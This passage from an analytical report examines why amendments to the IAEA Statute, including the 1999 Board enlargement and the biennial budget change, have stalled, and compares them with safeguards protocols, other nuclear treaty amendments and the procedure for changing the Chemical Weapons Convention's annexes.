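A determined campaign could easily beat that. Fourteen members accepted in 2001 alone, and four more years like it would be enough. But the 51 would have to come from governments that have not accepted in twenty-seven years, or in all their time as members if they joined later.

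The first Board amendment took about 16 months to collect 53 acceptances. The 1999 amendment took almost twelve years to reach the same number, with South Africa's acceptance in September 2011. Tunisia, which accepted the first amendment quickly in the 1960s, took ten and a half years to accept the 1999 one, and Ghana has not accepted it.

### Who has held back

The pattern of acceptances is nearly the opposite of what the negotiation would suggest. The European Union argued for as small an expansion as possible, yet all 27 of its present members have accepted the amendment. European states, counting Cyprus and Türkiye, account for 41 of the 70 acceptances. African states account for only ten, although the African group insisted on at least seven new seats.

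The same holds for individual governments. Kuwait, Egypt, Israel, Cuba, India, Iraq and Syria wrote to Gregoric in the summer of 1999, for themselves or for their groups. Of these, only Israel has accepted the amendment, in 2014. Canada, Japan, Slovenia, Morocco, Pakistan and Slovakia, which submitted texts between 1997 and 1999, have all accepted it, most of them within a year. Sudan, which submitted the African text of 1997, has not.

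One reason may be that each country stands to gain little. The amendment offers Africa one and two-thirds more seats to divide among at least 28 countries, so any one of them might wait many years for its turn. Each government has to complete its own legal procedure to accept the amendment, but it will share in the new seats whether or not it accepts. In 1962, by contrast, Ghana and Tunisia had good reason to expect the extra seats for themselves.

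Israel's place on the list may deter others, since every acceptance brings that decision closer. This cannot be the whole explanation, even among Arab states, because Algeria, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia accepted the amendment. In the 2024 debate, Kazakhstan's delegate spoke of strong opposition from many members "and even entire regional groups", without naming the groups, and said the amendment was unlikely ever to come into force.

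The United States, Russia, China and India, four of the world's main nuclear powers, have not accepted the amendment. All four sit on the Board every year as designated members, so enlargement would only dilute their votes. That alone does not seem to explain their position, because France, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and Canada are in much the same situation and had all accepted by the end of 2001.

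The four do not simply oppose the amendment. The United States has defended it in debate as the appropriate way to change the Board's composition. In 2024 the American delegate described its entry into force as a long-term solution that must not become an excuse for doing nothing in the meantime. He did not say whether or when his government would accept it. The United States is also the depositary, so it keeps the official record of acceptances, though it has not accepted the amendment itself.

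China told the same meeting that it was ready to work with everyone for the amendment's "quick entry into force", but did not explain why it had not accepted the amendment itself. Russia's delegate was less enthusiastic and said it was contrived to link the amendment with the problem of members that belong to no area. India backed eight new seats on behalf of its group in 1999, but has not accepted the amendment.

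Some governments think the text is out of date. Argentina's delegate said in 1999 that the areas in Article VI belonged to a world that no longer existed, though his country accepted the amendment less than three years later. Since 2015 Iran has criticised the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent" membership of technologically advanced states. Mayhew interprets this as a call for a different kind of Board, which eight more seats would not satisfy. The Republic of Korea warned in 2005 that members could not go on indefinitely as though they had agreed on nothing. The Conference has used almost the same words to encourage acceptance ever since.

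### Members outside every area

The Statute names eight areas but contains no procedure for assigning members to them. In practice, informal regional groups agree on candidates for the elected seats, and the General Conference usually just confirms their choice. The agency's staff cannot place a state in a group, and no group has to admit one. A state that belongs to no group, which delegates call "arealess", has nobody to put it forward as a candidate.

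Israel has been a member without a regional group since 1957. Most of the other members without one joined the agency after the Soviet Union broke up or are small countries in South East Asia and the Pacific. Kazakhstan, the world's largest producer of uranium, became a member in 1994 and spent three decades trying to join a group. In August 2023 it circulated a list of 17 members without a group, and that September it brought a resolution on their "sovereign equality" to the General Conference.

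The resolution, IAEA (2023), encouraged the groups to be flexible, welcomed a Group of Friends to work on the problem and called on all members to accept the 1999 amendment. The Conference adopted it by 99 votes to two, with 16 abstentions. According to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Advocates for Sovereign Equality of IAEA Member States* (2023), its 56 co-sponsors included China and the United States. Neither country has yet accepted the amendment.

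A 98 per cent majority would be more than enough to approve the list in paragraph K, but the resolution did not say where any state should be placed. In a later paper, Slovenia, as chair of the Group of Friends, proposed placing seven of the 17 states in South East Asia and the Pacific, four in the Middle East and South Asia, three in the Far East, two in Eastern Europe, and Israel in Western Europe, its grouping at the United Nations. Argentina, the next chair, suggested penalising any group that left an application unanswered by making it give up one of its elected seats, once, to a state outside the groups. Mayhew reports that neither idea gained much support.

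The groups have moved faster when they dealt with one applicant at a time. By September 2024 Bahrain and Nepal had joined the Middle East and South Asia group and Brunei had joined South East Asia and the Pacific, which left 14 states without a group. But some members of the Eastern Europe group blocked Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Russia and Belarus, also members, regretted this, and Russia's delegate said that some of the objectors had themselves joined without difficulty after the Soviet collapse. The Middle East and South Asia group turned Israel down. Iran defended the groups' right to set conditions and said it would support only applicants that belong to the NPT, which excludes Israel.

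Kazakhstan said the resistance came from countries that feared a longer wait for a Board seat, wanted to keep a privileged place in their group, or bore grudges. Its delegate threatened to take the matter to the International Court of Justice, to stand for the Board without a group's backing and to suspend voluntary payments to the agency. The Bahamas pointed out that belonging to a group does not guarantee a seat either, since Caribbean states make up more than a third of the Latin American group and none has ever served on the Board.

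Kazakhstan carried out the second of its threats just before the 2025 General Conference, when it announced that it would contest the Far East seat the Philippines expected to fill. Delegates feared that the contest would disrupt the session, and they negotiated on the plenary floor until they agreed that the Far East group would admit Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan unless someone objected before the Board's November meeting. The Philippines took the seat, as Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA wraps annual conference with key nuclear resolutions* (2025) reported, and Kazakhstan entered the group.

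By Mayhew's count, twelve members remained outside in September 2026. Removing the countries admitted since 2023 from Slovenia's list leaves Israel, Turkmenistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Cambodia, Laos and six Pacific island states. Of these, the official record lists only Israel, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan as having accepted the amendment.

These admissions may help or hurt the amendment. They shorten the list of disputed names, and the campaign that produced them also prompted Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan to accept the amendment. But they also remove the grievance that drove the campaign. Kazakhstan argued in 2024 that its admission should not have to wait for the amendment, and a year later it had a route to the Board without it. Argentina described a circular problem in which governments have no real incentive to accept the amendment until the groups have admitted the states outside them,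 while Brazil and others present the amendment as the best way to get those states admitted. South Korea's answer was to pursue admissions and the amendment at the same time.

Nobody has produced an agreed list. When Mayhew asked governments whether a draft existed, some said that the mere existence of one would be too sensitive, and others said that there were several. The Board that took office in September 2026 includes Jordan, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. If those three still held the position Kuwait set out in 1998, they would need only one more vote to defeat any list that placed Israel in the Middle East.

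## The 1999 budget amendment and domestic acceptance

The General Conference approved two amendments on 1 October 1999. One enlarges the Board, and the other changes one word in Article XIV.A, which deals with the agency's budget. Neither is in force, and fewer states have accepted the budget amendment. Politics could explain why the enlargement has stalled, because it changes who has power in the agency. It is a much less convincing explanation for the budget amendment, which does not change the seats on the Board.

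### From "annual" to "biennial"

Article XIV.A requires the Board to send the General Conference "the annual budget estimates for the expenses of the Agency". The Conference's resolution, published as the IAEA's *Amendment of Article XIV.A of the Statute* (1999), replaces "annual" with "biennial", so that members would vote on a budget every two years.

The agency already planned its work two years at a time, but members funded it only one year at a time. According to a report by the Board under the same title, IAEA (1999), the agency's staff could offer only preliminary estimates for the second year, which they revised after reviewing the whole programme again. This required new instructions, internal reviews, consultations with members and another bulky budget document, although most of the changes affected only individual tasks. The staff expected two-year budgets to leave more time for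 checking results. The change would also match the practice of the rest of the UN system.

The staff had first suggested removing the length of the budget period from the Statute and leaving it to the agency's Financial Regulations, which states can change without ratifying anything. The approved text instead puts "biennial" in the Statute, so a later move to three-year budgets would need another amendment.

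Miroslav Gregoric, who was also trying to broker the deal on the Board's size, submitted the amendment by letter on Slovenia's behalf on 28 June 1999. The Board reported considerable support and mentioned no opposition. The Conference approved the text 95 days after the letter, just over the 90 days' notice that the Statute requires.

### Sixty-two acceptances

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article XIV, paragraph A, of the Statute* listed 62 acceptances in June 2026, the latest from Namibia on 29 November 2023. With 181 IAEA members, the amendment needs 121 acceptances, so it is 59 short. In August 2007, it needed 96 and was 52 short.

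The table counts new acceptances of both 1999 amendments by date of deposit.

| Period | Budget amendment | Board amendment |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2001 | 25 | 25 |
| 2002–2004 | 12 | 16 |
| 2005–2009 | 10 | 9 |
| 2010–2014 | 10 | 10 |
| 2015–2019 | 3 | 2 |
| 2020 to mid-2026 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 62 | 70 |

Sixteen states accepted the budget amendment in 2001, more than in any other year. Only five have accepted it since the end of 2014: Ecuador, San Marino, Kazakhstan, Belgium and Namibia. Meanwhile, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), 20 countries joined the agency in ten years, which would raise the number of acceptances needed by about 13.

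The IAEA has repeatedly reminded governments to accept the amendment. The Director General wrote to members in 1999, 2000, 2002 and 2005, as the IAEA's *Amendment to Article XIV.A of the Statute* (2005) records, and the agency's External Auditor also urged them to finish ratifying. Every year from 2005 to 2024, the General Conference adopted a decision urging the remaining members to accept. In its 2023 decision, it noted that two-year budgeting was virtually universal among UN organisations. Namibia accepted two months later, but no member did so in the year after the 2024 decision, according to the IAEA's *Amendement de l'article XIV.A du Statut* (2025).

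The agency's 2005 report listed 38 acceptances of the budget amendment, but the correct figure was probably 37. The report included an acceptance by Mexico dated 15 April 2003, which is when Mexico accepted the Board amendment. Later lists date Mexico's acceptance of the budget amendment to 11 January 2012.

### The two lists compared

Fifty-six states have accepted both amendments, and 51 of them deposited both acceptances on the same day. These governments seem to have treated the enlargement of the Board and the one-word change to the budget article as a single matter. The five exceptions are Finland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Mexico and Tunisia. Japan accepted the Board amendment in May 2000 and the budget amendment four years later. Finland accepted the budget amendment first and the Board amendment 22 months later.

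Six states have accepted only the budget amendment: Iran (2001), Seychelles (2005), Kenya (2007), Syria (2010), Australia (2014) and Ecuador (2016).

Fourteen states have accepted only the Board amendment, according to the Treaty Database. Morocco was the first, in 2000, followed by Afghanistan, Ethiopia and Panama in 2004, El Salvador in 2005, Libya in 2007, Uruguay in 2012 and Israel in 2014. Uzbekistan, Burkina Faso, Turkmenistan, Honduras, Niger and Senegal have accepted it since July 2023.

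By the end of 2019, the Board amendment had 62 acceptances and the budget amendment had 60. The two are legally separate, so a government that objected to the new Board could still have accepted the two-year budget. If objections to the Board amendment were the main obstacle, the budget amendment should have had many more acceptances.

Political objections may explain why some of the six states accepted only the budget amendment. Syria had complained about the 90 per cent rule in 1999, and Iran has since criticised the near-permanent seats of advanced nuclear states. Australia's choice also looks deliberate, because its government went through the procedure for the budget amendment in 2014 but not for the other amendment. But Kenya and Seychelles belong to the region that pressed hardest for more seats, so they are unlikely to have held back because they opposed enlargement.

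The larger group, 105 members, has accepted neither amendment. It includes the United States, Russia, China and India, as well as Egypt, Kuwait, Cuba and Iraq, which all took part in the argument over Board seats. Their views on that issue do not explain why they have ignored the budget amendment. Some large contributors might prefer to keep yearly control over the agency's budget, but Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom also pay large shares and have accepted the amendment. Inattention is the likelier explanation for most of the 105.

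Recent acceptances also suggest that promotion helps. Since the start of 2024 the Board amendment has gained five acceptances and the budget amendment none. In 2025 the IAEA reported that the Director General had raised the Board amendment in bilateral meetings, that the agency had joined a side event to promote it, and that its lawyers had new material for governments. The agency's report on the budget amendment, issued four days earlier, describes no comparable campaign. Kazakhstan's campaign for the states outside the regional groups probably also helped the Board amendment.

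### Two-year planning without the amendment

The agency could get part of the benefit without waiting for the amendment. On 8 June 1999, almost three weeks before Slovenia made its proposal, the Board endorsed what the staff called an interim solution, under which the agency would publish one full programme and budget document every two years. For the second year it would issue only a short update on price changes and any significant programme changes, such as moving money between major areas of work.

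The scheme also let the agency carry unspent money from the first year into the second. Under the old rules, it had to return that money to members even when a project was only a few months late. The scheme also moved the start of the cycle from odd to even years, as elsewhere in the UN, with 2001 as a one-year transition. These changes required revising the Financial Regulations, but no ratification.

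The IAEA still uses the interim solution twenty-seven years later. Its programme for 2026–2027 proposes an operating budget of €436.1 million for each year, but its draft resolutions cover spending for 2026 only, so the second year needs its own vote. Similarly, *The Agency's Budget Update for 2025* contained a separate set of resolutions for the second year of the 2024–2025 programme.

So the amendment would still mainly let members vote on the budget once every two years instead of every year. The IAEA's *Amendment to Article XIV.A of the Statute* (2022) told members that annual budgets took up "considerable resources" for them and for the staff, but did not estimate the saving. Annual votes also have some use. Members approved a revised budget for 2023, the second year of a two-year programme, to offset part of that year's inflation. They could presumably have done this under a two-year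 budget too, but they would have had to reopen a figure they had already agreed.

The workaround has probably removed much of the reason to accept the budget amendment. Fourteen states accepted only the Board amendment, although adding the budget amendment to the acceptance they were already preparing would have taken little extra work. This is better evidence than the timing of acceptances, which cannot prove the point because most governments dealt with both amendments together, and acceptances of the Board amendment slowed just as much without any workaround.

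### What acceptance requires in the United States

Under the Statute, each member accepts amendments through its own "constitutional processes". In most countries the foreign ministry has to get legal advice, consult other ministries, obtain cabinet approval and, where the constitution requires it, take the text to parliament. A one-word change may go through much the same steps as a major one.

In the United States, the president sends the amendment to the Senate, where two-thirds of the senators present must consent. The president can then ratify it and deposit the acceptance.

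Section 2026 of title 22 of the US Code, which dates from August 1957, penalises a refusal but not a delay. It applies when the agency has adopted an amendment, the Senate has refused consent "by formal vote", and the Senate has notified the president. All further authority under four earlier sections then ends. According to the US Code's *International Atomic Energy Agency Participation*, those sections cover the appointment of American representatives to the agency, the purposes of participation and reports to Congress, the representatives' actions and votes, and funding. The Secretary of State keeps enough authority to settle debts, pay salaries and wind up American participation in an orderly way.

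The penalty makes most sense in light of Article XVIII. The Senate had agreed to one Statute in 1957 and presumably did not want two-thirds of the members to commit the country to a different one. Section 2026 would leave the government with almost no legal power to take part in the agency, though it does not itself withdraw the United States.

Section 2026 does not make clear when an amendment counts as "adopted", because it refers to Article XVIII.C, which requires both approval by the Conference and acceptance by two-thirds of the members. If "adopted" means approved by the Conference, a Senate refusal of either 1999 amendment would end the authority now. If it means that both conditions have been met, a refusal would end the authority only once enough other states had accepted the amendment.

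On the first reading, a senator who merely disliked two-year budgets could oppose them only by voting to end American participation in nuclear inspections, and 34 such votes in a full Senate would be enough to end it. That is a large risk for a small gain in efficiency. The Senate does sometimes reject treaties, and it voted down the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48 twelve days after the General Conference approved the 1999 amendments.

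Probably no president has sent either 1999 amendment to the Senate, but the only evidence is the lack of any known message of transmittal like Reagan's in 1985. A formal refusal is easier to rule out, because American representatives still sit on the Board and the Code still authorizes their work.

### Australia, where parliament has no veto

Australia's government can accept a treaty without parliament's consent. It normally tables the text first, with an analysis of the national interest, and waits 15 or 20 sitting days before taking binding action. The Joint Standing Committee on Treaties, which has members from both houses, can inquire into any tabled treaty. The committee reports to parliament, but the government may go ahead against its advice. Parliament has to legislate only if the treaty requires a change in Australian law.

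This procedure has no equivalent of the Senate's two-thirds vote or of section 2026. Australia still did not accept the budget amendment until 7 October 2014, fifteen years after the Conference approved it. The parliamentary stage would ordinarily take months, so most of the delay probably came before a department took up the amendment. Canada and the United Kingdom, which also have parliamentary governments, had accepted both amendments by early January 2001.

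## Nuclear obligations added without amending the IAEA Statute

The two-year budget scheme let the IAEA change how it worked without waiting for members to accept an amendment. States have also expanded the agency's main job, inspecting nuclear material, without amending the Statute. Articles II and III, which set out the agency's objectives and functions, have never changed. Article II and the opening of Article III read the same today as in HMSO's *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1958), the copy printed for the British Parliament. Yet by mid-2025 the agency had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states, more than it has members.

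States took on the new obligations in separate agreements that bind only the states that join them. This has been much faster than amending the Statute, but it has left inspectors with different rights in different countries.

### Safeguards on request

Article III.A.5 of the IAEA Statute authorises the agency to apply safeguards to materials, equipment and services that it supplies or supervises. It also lets the agency apply safeguards to any arrangement between states at the parties' request, and to any of a state's nuclear activities at that state's request. A safeguards document from the 1960s, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), cites Article III.A.5 as the authority for the whole inspection system.

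In 1956, the Statute's drafters expected the agency to hold and distribute nuclear material itself, and they included a long article on how to store it. But countries mostly bought reactors and fuel from each other and asked the agency to inspect them. The clause on inspections by request therefore became much more important than the one on the agency's own supplies.

The NPT depends on the same clause. Legally, the treaty's parties put the new obligation in the NPT and left the Statute unchanged, although *International Atomic Energy Agency* (2021), a monograph from the American think tank FDD, describes them as having expanded the agency's mission in 1970. A party without nuclear weapons meets that obligation by signing a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material. By signing, it makes the request that the Statute calls for, even though the NPT requires it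 to sign.

Article III also limits this flexibility. Paragraph D makes the agency's activities subject to its agreements with states and requires it to respect their sovereign rights, so inspectors cannot go beyond what a state has agreed to. A state can ask for safeguards only on activities "in the field of atomic energy".

### Iraq and the Model Additional Protocol

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors acting under a UN Security Council resolution found that Iraq had secretly been trying to enrich uranium for weapons. Iraq belonged to the NPT and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. IAEA inspectors had regularly visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, but they had no routine right to enter other buildings at the site where some of the secret work took place.

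The existing agreements gave the agency some power to deal with this. They cover undeclared as well as declared material, and they allow the agency to request a special inspection. But when it asked North Korea for one in 1993, the government refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

The agency's staff divided the possible remedies by whether they needed new legal authority. The agency began using those that did not, such as taking environmental samples in places inspectors could already enter, under its existing agreements. The rest went to Committee 24, a committee of member states, and the Board approved the resulting text, the Model Additional Protocol, on 15 May 1997. A volume of the *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (2010), a study funded by the US Department of Energy, covers the committee's main disputes.

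Some stages of the nuclear fuel cycle come under safeguards only if a state has an Additional Protocol, according to an NTI tutorial. A state that adopts the protocol must also tell the agency about its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make certain equipment, such as centrifuge parts. It must describe every building on its nuclear sites as well.

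Inspectors can then visit these places, normally with 24 hours' notice. Inspectors already at a site can ask to see another building there with as little as two hours' notice. They can also ask to take environmental samples at places the state has not declared. The agency is not allowed to inspect everything systematically, and the state can protect commercial secrets by managing what inspectors see. Even so, the protocol closes the gap that Iraq exploited at Tuwaitha.

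### Why the protocol is voluntary

The Board could approve a model but not impose it on states. Each comprehensive safeguards agreement is a treaty between the agency and a state (or sometimes a group of states), so the agency cannot rewrite it alone.

Amending the Statute would not have been an easy alternative. Unless the amendment ended the principle that inspectors go only where a state has asked for safeguards, states would still have needed to revise their own agreements. The amendment would also have bound no state until two-thirds of the members had accepted it, and it could not have bound NPT parties that were not members of the agency.

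Each state could begin applying the protocol as soon as it was ready. Australia's protocol came into force in December 1997, seven months after the Board approved the model. States with comprehensive agreements must accept all the measures in the model, so they cannot accept the reporting duties but refuse the visits. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT, and states outside the treaty, may choose which measures to accept.

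According to IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 144 states had protocols in force on 30 June 2025. Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026, according to EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), bringing the total to at least 146. The 1999 amendment on the Board's size, which has been open to states for almost as long, has 70 acceptances.

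There are also more protocols than the 121 acceptances that a Statute amendment now needs, although not every state with a protocol belongs to the agency. If members had put the same measures in an amendment and accepted it at the same pace, the amendment would probably be in force by now and would bind members that have refused the protocol. But this comparison is too favorable to the amendment route. Governments accepted the protocol knowing that it would bind only themselves, and many might have voted against a text that could force inspections on an unwilling member. Outvoted members could also have left the agency.

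Some changes need no new consent, because the agency can decide how to use the rights it already has. In 2019 its staff began standardising how they plan inspections. They now estimate how long a state would need to obtain weapons material by each possible route, and check the quicker routes more intensively. By mid-2025 they had applied the revised method to 45 states. The IAEA told members that this changed neither their obligations nor the agency's rights.

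### The states without a protocol

In mid-2025, 47 states had a safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol in force. They included Iran, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Argentina, Brazil, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. Many of the others have little or no nuclear material, but the protocol is not in force in several of the countries where it would matter most.

Egypt has long objected to accepting further inspections while Israel stays outside the NPT. Brazil has argued that the nuclear-weapon states should disarm before asking others for more, and it also wants to protect its enrichment technology. Argentina and Brazil already inspect each other through a joint agency.

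Iran signed a protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the measures voluntarily until 2006, and again from 2016 to 2021 under its nuclear deal with the major powers. It stopped both times as its disputes with other governments worsened. If Iran had ratified the protocol, stopping would have breached a binding agreement. Ratification would not have guaranteed access, since Iran has also obstructed inspections under its comprehensive agreement, which remains in force.

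Saudi Arabia signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States in July 2026 that could eventually allow it to enrich uranium. That September, the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said that the kingdom would not sign the Additional Protocol but would accept very similar oversight of enrichment, conversion and reprocessing, according to nuclear-news' *U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Clears Vienna Hurdle As Congress Review Continues* (2026), a repost of an Oil Price article. Inspectors could arrive with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. The arrangement would therefore omit much of what the protocol adds, because the protocol was introduced in 1997 to find undeclared nuclear work.

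Governments also disagree about whether the protocol is really optional. The EU says that a comprehensive agreement and the protocol together form the "current verification standard" under the NPT. The treaty's 2010 Review Conference described joining as each state's sovereign decision, but added that a protocol in force is a legal obligation. Supporters can put pressure on states that refuse, for example by selling sensitive technology only to states that have a protocol, but the Saudi deal suggests that a valued customer can get an exception.

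These differences affect what the agency can say publicly about each country. The table uses the results for 2024 that Nuclear Engineering International reported.

| Arrangement | States | The agency's conclusion for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation unfinished | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
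| Comprehensive agreement, no Additional Protocol | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement with the old small quantities text | 15 | None |
| Agreement covering particular items (India, Israel and Pakistan) | 3 | Those items remained in peaceful use |
| Voluntary agreement with a nuclear-weapon state | 5 | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful use or left safeguards as the agreement allows |

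So the agency could rule out both diversion of declared material and secret nuclear work in only 75 of the 190 states. Three more NPT parties had no safeguards agreement in force, and the agency could not draw any conclusions about them. A protocol is not enough by itself, because the agency had not finished checking 61 of the states that had one.

### Small quantities protocols

The 15 states in the fourth row had an old version of the small quantities protocol, an attachment to a comprehensive agreement for countries with little or no nuclear material. The agency standardised the protocol in 1974 to spare both sides unnecessary paperwork. The original text suspends a state's duty to give the agency an initial report on its nuclear material, and the agency's right to carry out verification there. A state could therefore have a comprehensive safeguards agreement without ever letting inspectors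 confirm that it had little or no nuclear material.

In September 2005 the Board decided that this was a weakness in the safeguards system and approved a revised text. It restores the initial report and the right to inspect, and is not available to a country that has a nuclear facility or has decided to build one. The Board could insist on the revised text for future protocols, but to change those already in force, it had to authorise the Director General to exchange letters with each state.

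Saudi Arabia had signed the original text three months before the Board's decision. It kept that text until 2024, even while building a research reactor, and then gave up its small quantities protocol altogether. Bolivia, Fiji, Mongolia, Oman and Sierra Leone switched to the revised text the same year. By mid-2025, 86 states had the revised text and 13 still had the original, almost twenty years after the Board called it a weakness.

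Most of these holdouts probably have nothing to hide. A small foreign ministry may never have found time to answer the agency's letter, and many governments have ignored the budget amendment in the same way. But the agency has now made inaction more noticeable by refusing to draw any safeguards conclusion for states with the old text. Gaps in coverage also tend to occur together. In 2024, 14 of the 15 states with the old text had no Additional Protocol either.

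### The physical protection amendment, 2005 to 2016

States have also adopted amendments to other nuclear treaties for which the IAEA is depositary. Each treaty has its own parties and amendment rules, so amending one does not change the Statute.

The 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material originally dealt mainly with guarding material during international transport. In July 2005 its parties adopted an amendment that extends it to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use, storage and transport. According to Energy Jobline (2025), the amendment adds smuggling and sabotage to the list of crimes and provides for more cooperation between governments if sabotage occurs.

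The amendment needed ratification by two-thirds of the parties, the same fraction as an amendment to the Statute, but it binds only those that ratify it. The convention had 152 parties at the time, so 102 had to ratify. Nicaragua was the last of these, in April 2016, and the amendment came into force on 8 May, almost eleven years after its adoption.

It most likely succeeded because national leaders made it a priority. President Obama held the first Nuclear Security Summit in 2010, and three more followed, the last in Washington about a week before Nicaragua's ratification. Leaders at the 2012 summit in Seoul set 2014 as the target for bringing the amendment into force. They missed that target, but the summits gave each government a regular deadline for reporting its progress to the others. No comparable event has pushed governments to accept the 1999 Statute amendments.

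Even the United States, which hosted the summits, took about seven years to ratify the amendment after the Senate consented to it in 2008. Congress did not pass the criminal laws needed to carry it out until June 2015, and ratification followed the next month. An amendment that requires new national laws gives parliaments more work than one that changes the number of seats on the Board, so it is more striking that this one progressed faster.

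The IAEA has also made joining simpler for new parties, which can accept the convention and its amendment in a single document. Parties that joined earlier and never ratified the amendment remain bound only by the original convention.

### Switzerland's proposal after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Switzerland later proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which sets general safety duties for civil nuclear power plants. It would have required new plants to be designed to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid radioactive releases that caused long-term contamination outside the site. More controversially, it would also have applied these objectives to existing plants to identify improvements that their operators should make.

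Under Article 32 of the convention, in the text circulated by the IAEA, parties that cannot agree on an amendment by consensus may send it to a diplomatic conference by a two-thirds vote. Abstentions count as votes at this stage, so abstaining makes approval harder. The conference can then adopt the amendment by a two-thirds vote of all parties. Three-quarters of the parties must then ratify it, and it binds only those that do.

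The Swiss proposal got as far as the diplomatic conference, which met in Vienna in February 2015. The convention had 77 parties, so 52 would have had to vote for the amendment and 58 to ratify it. The United States, which had the world's largest fleet of reactors, led the opposition. It worried about what the amendment would require of older plants, where changing the basic design can be extremely expensive or impossible. American officials also argued that ratification would take years and leave countries under different rules.

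Several European governments favoured stronger rules, and the EU had already put a similar objective into its own binding law in 2014. But the parties could not agree on the amendment, so they adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety by consensus instead of forcing a vote. The declaration repeats the Swiss objective for new plants. For existing plants, it calls for regular safety assessments and for improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable".

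The declaration is not legally binding, but it took effect immediately and covered all the parties, including the United States. The parties also agreed to discuss it when they review each other's safety reports. The American objection about delay was reasonable, since the physical protection amendment had by then gone almost ten years without entering into force. The drawback was that no party took on a legal duty to improve an existing plant.

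### The compensation amendment of 2026

The newest amendment concerns the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, which provides extra money for victims of a nuclear accident when national compensation runs out. Its parties contribute according to their nuclear capacity and their share of the UN budget, so even a state without reactors may currently have to pay. The Ghana Embassy in Vienna says worries about such costs explain why only three African states are parties.

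Four parties, the one-third minimum required, asked for a conference to change this. On 13 January 2026 the conference adopted by consensus an amendment that exempts states with no nuclear reactors. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on an Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation* (2026) lists 11 of the 12 parties as attending, all except Benin.

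The British government laid the amendment before both houses on 22 April, according to UK Parliament's *Amendment, done at Vienna on 13 January 2026, to the Convention* (2026). It had not yet ratified the amendment, but it expected to do so quickly and needed no new legislation. Only Benin and Montenegro would stop contributing, which would reduce the fund by about £4,000. The government hopes that the exemption will persuade more countries without reactors to join.

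The amendment will enter into force only when every party has ratified it. After that, new parties can join only the amended convention. According to the department's memorandum, this keeps a single version in force for everyone, which avoids the uneven coverage of the Additional Protocol and the physical protection amendment. Requiring every party to ratify also lets any one of them delay the change indefinitely, but with only 12 parties that risk is smaller than under the CWC. On the assumptions of the earlier CWC example, the chance that all 12 ratify within ten years is about 89 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for 97 states.

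The number of ratifications needed may grow before the amendment takes effect. The text in the British foreign ministry's *Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2026) requires ratification by every state that is a party to the convention on the day the amendment takes effect. The European Parliament's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage and its amendment* (2026) summarises a proposal to let Lithuania and Poland join both the convention and the amendment. If they joined the convention before the amendment took effect, it would need 14 ratifications instead of 12.

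## Changing the Chemical Weapons Convention's annexes

One negative vote defeats an amendment to the CWC, and every state that votes yes must ratify the amendment before it takes effect. No Amendment Conference appears to have met since the treaty came into force in 1997, and the treaty's articles seem never to have changed.

The best evidence that the Convention's articles had not been amended by 2020 is indirect. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, called the addition of several nerve agents to the treaty's schedules its "first ever modification". They overlooked two earlier changes to the annexes, but as specialists in chemical weapons, they would hardly have missed an amendment to the articles.

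The annex changes took effect in 1999, 2005 and 2020. All three went through a quicker procedure that binds every party without ratification.

### How an annex change works

The CWC has three annexes. The Annex on Chemicals contains the schedules, the Verification Annex sets detailed rules for declarations, inspections and the destruction of weapons, and the Confidentiality Annex covers the handling of secrets. The annexes have the same legal force as the articles, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, an American commentary on the treaty.

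Paragraphs 4 and 5 of Article XV set out the procedure for changing the annexes. Any party may send a proposal to the Director-General, who forwards it to all the other parties and has 60 days to evaluate its consequences for the treaty. Within 90 days of receiving the proposal, the 41-member Executive Council must recommend that the parties adopt or reject it. The recommendation becomes final if no party objects within the next 90 days.

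If even one party objects, the Conference of the States Parties decides at its next session. It treats the proposal as a matter of substance, so it seeks consensus and, failing that, needs two-thirds of the votes cast. A change approved either way takes effect for all parties 180 days after the Director-General notifies them of the approval, unless the Council or the Conference has chosen a different period.

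An unopposed proposal can therefore become binding in about a year: 90 days for the Council, 90 for objections and 180 after notification. The Director-General's 60 days run at the same time as the Council's 90.

The CWC's annex procedure also treats a government's silence as consent, whereas in the IAEA silence helps keep an amendment out of force. A government that opposes a recommendation must object within 90 days, and its objection only forces a decision by the Conference, where it could lose.

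This route cannot change the Convention's articles. It can change the annexes, but only on administrative or technical matters, except that every change to the Annex on Chemicals must be made this way, however politically important it is. Three sets of annex provisions can be changed only by a full amendment. The main one is Part X of the Verification Annex, on challenge inspections. These allow a party to demand an inspection, at short notice, of any site in another party's territory where it suspects a breach. The others are the definitions that relate only to challenge inspections, and the two sections of the Confidentiality Annex on the general principles for handling secrets and on protecting sensitive sites during inspections.

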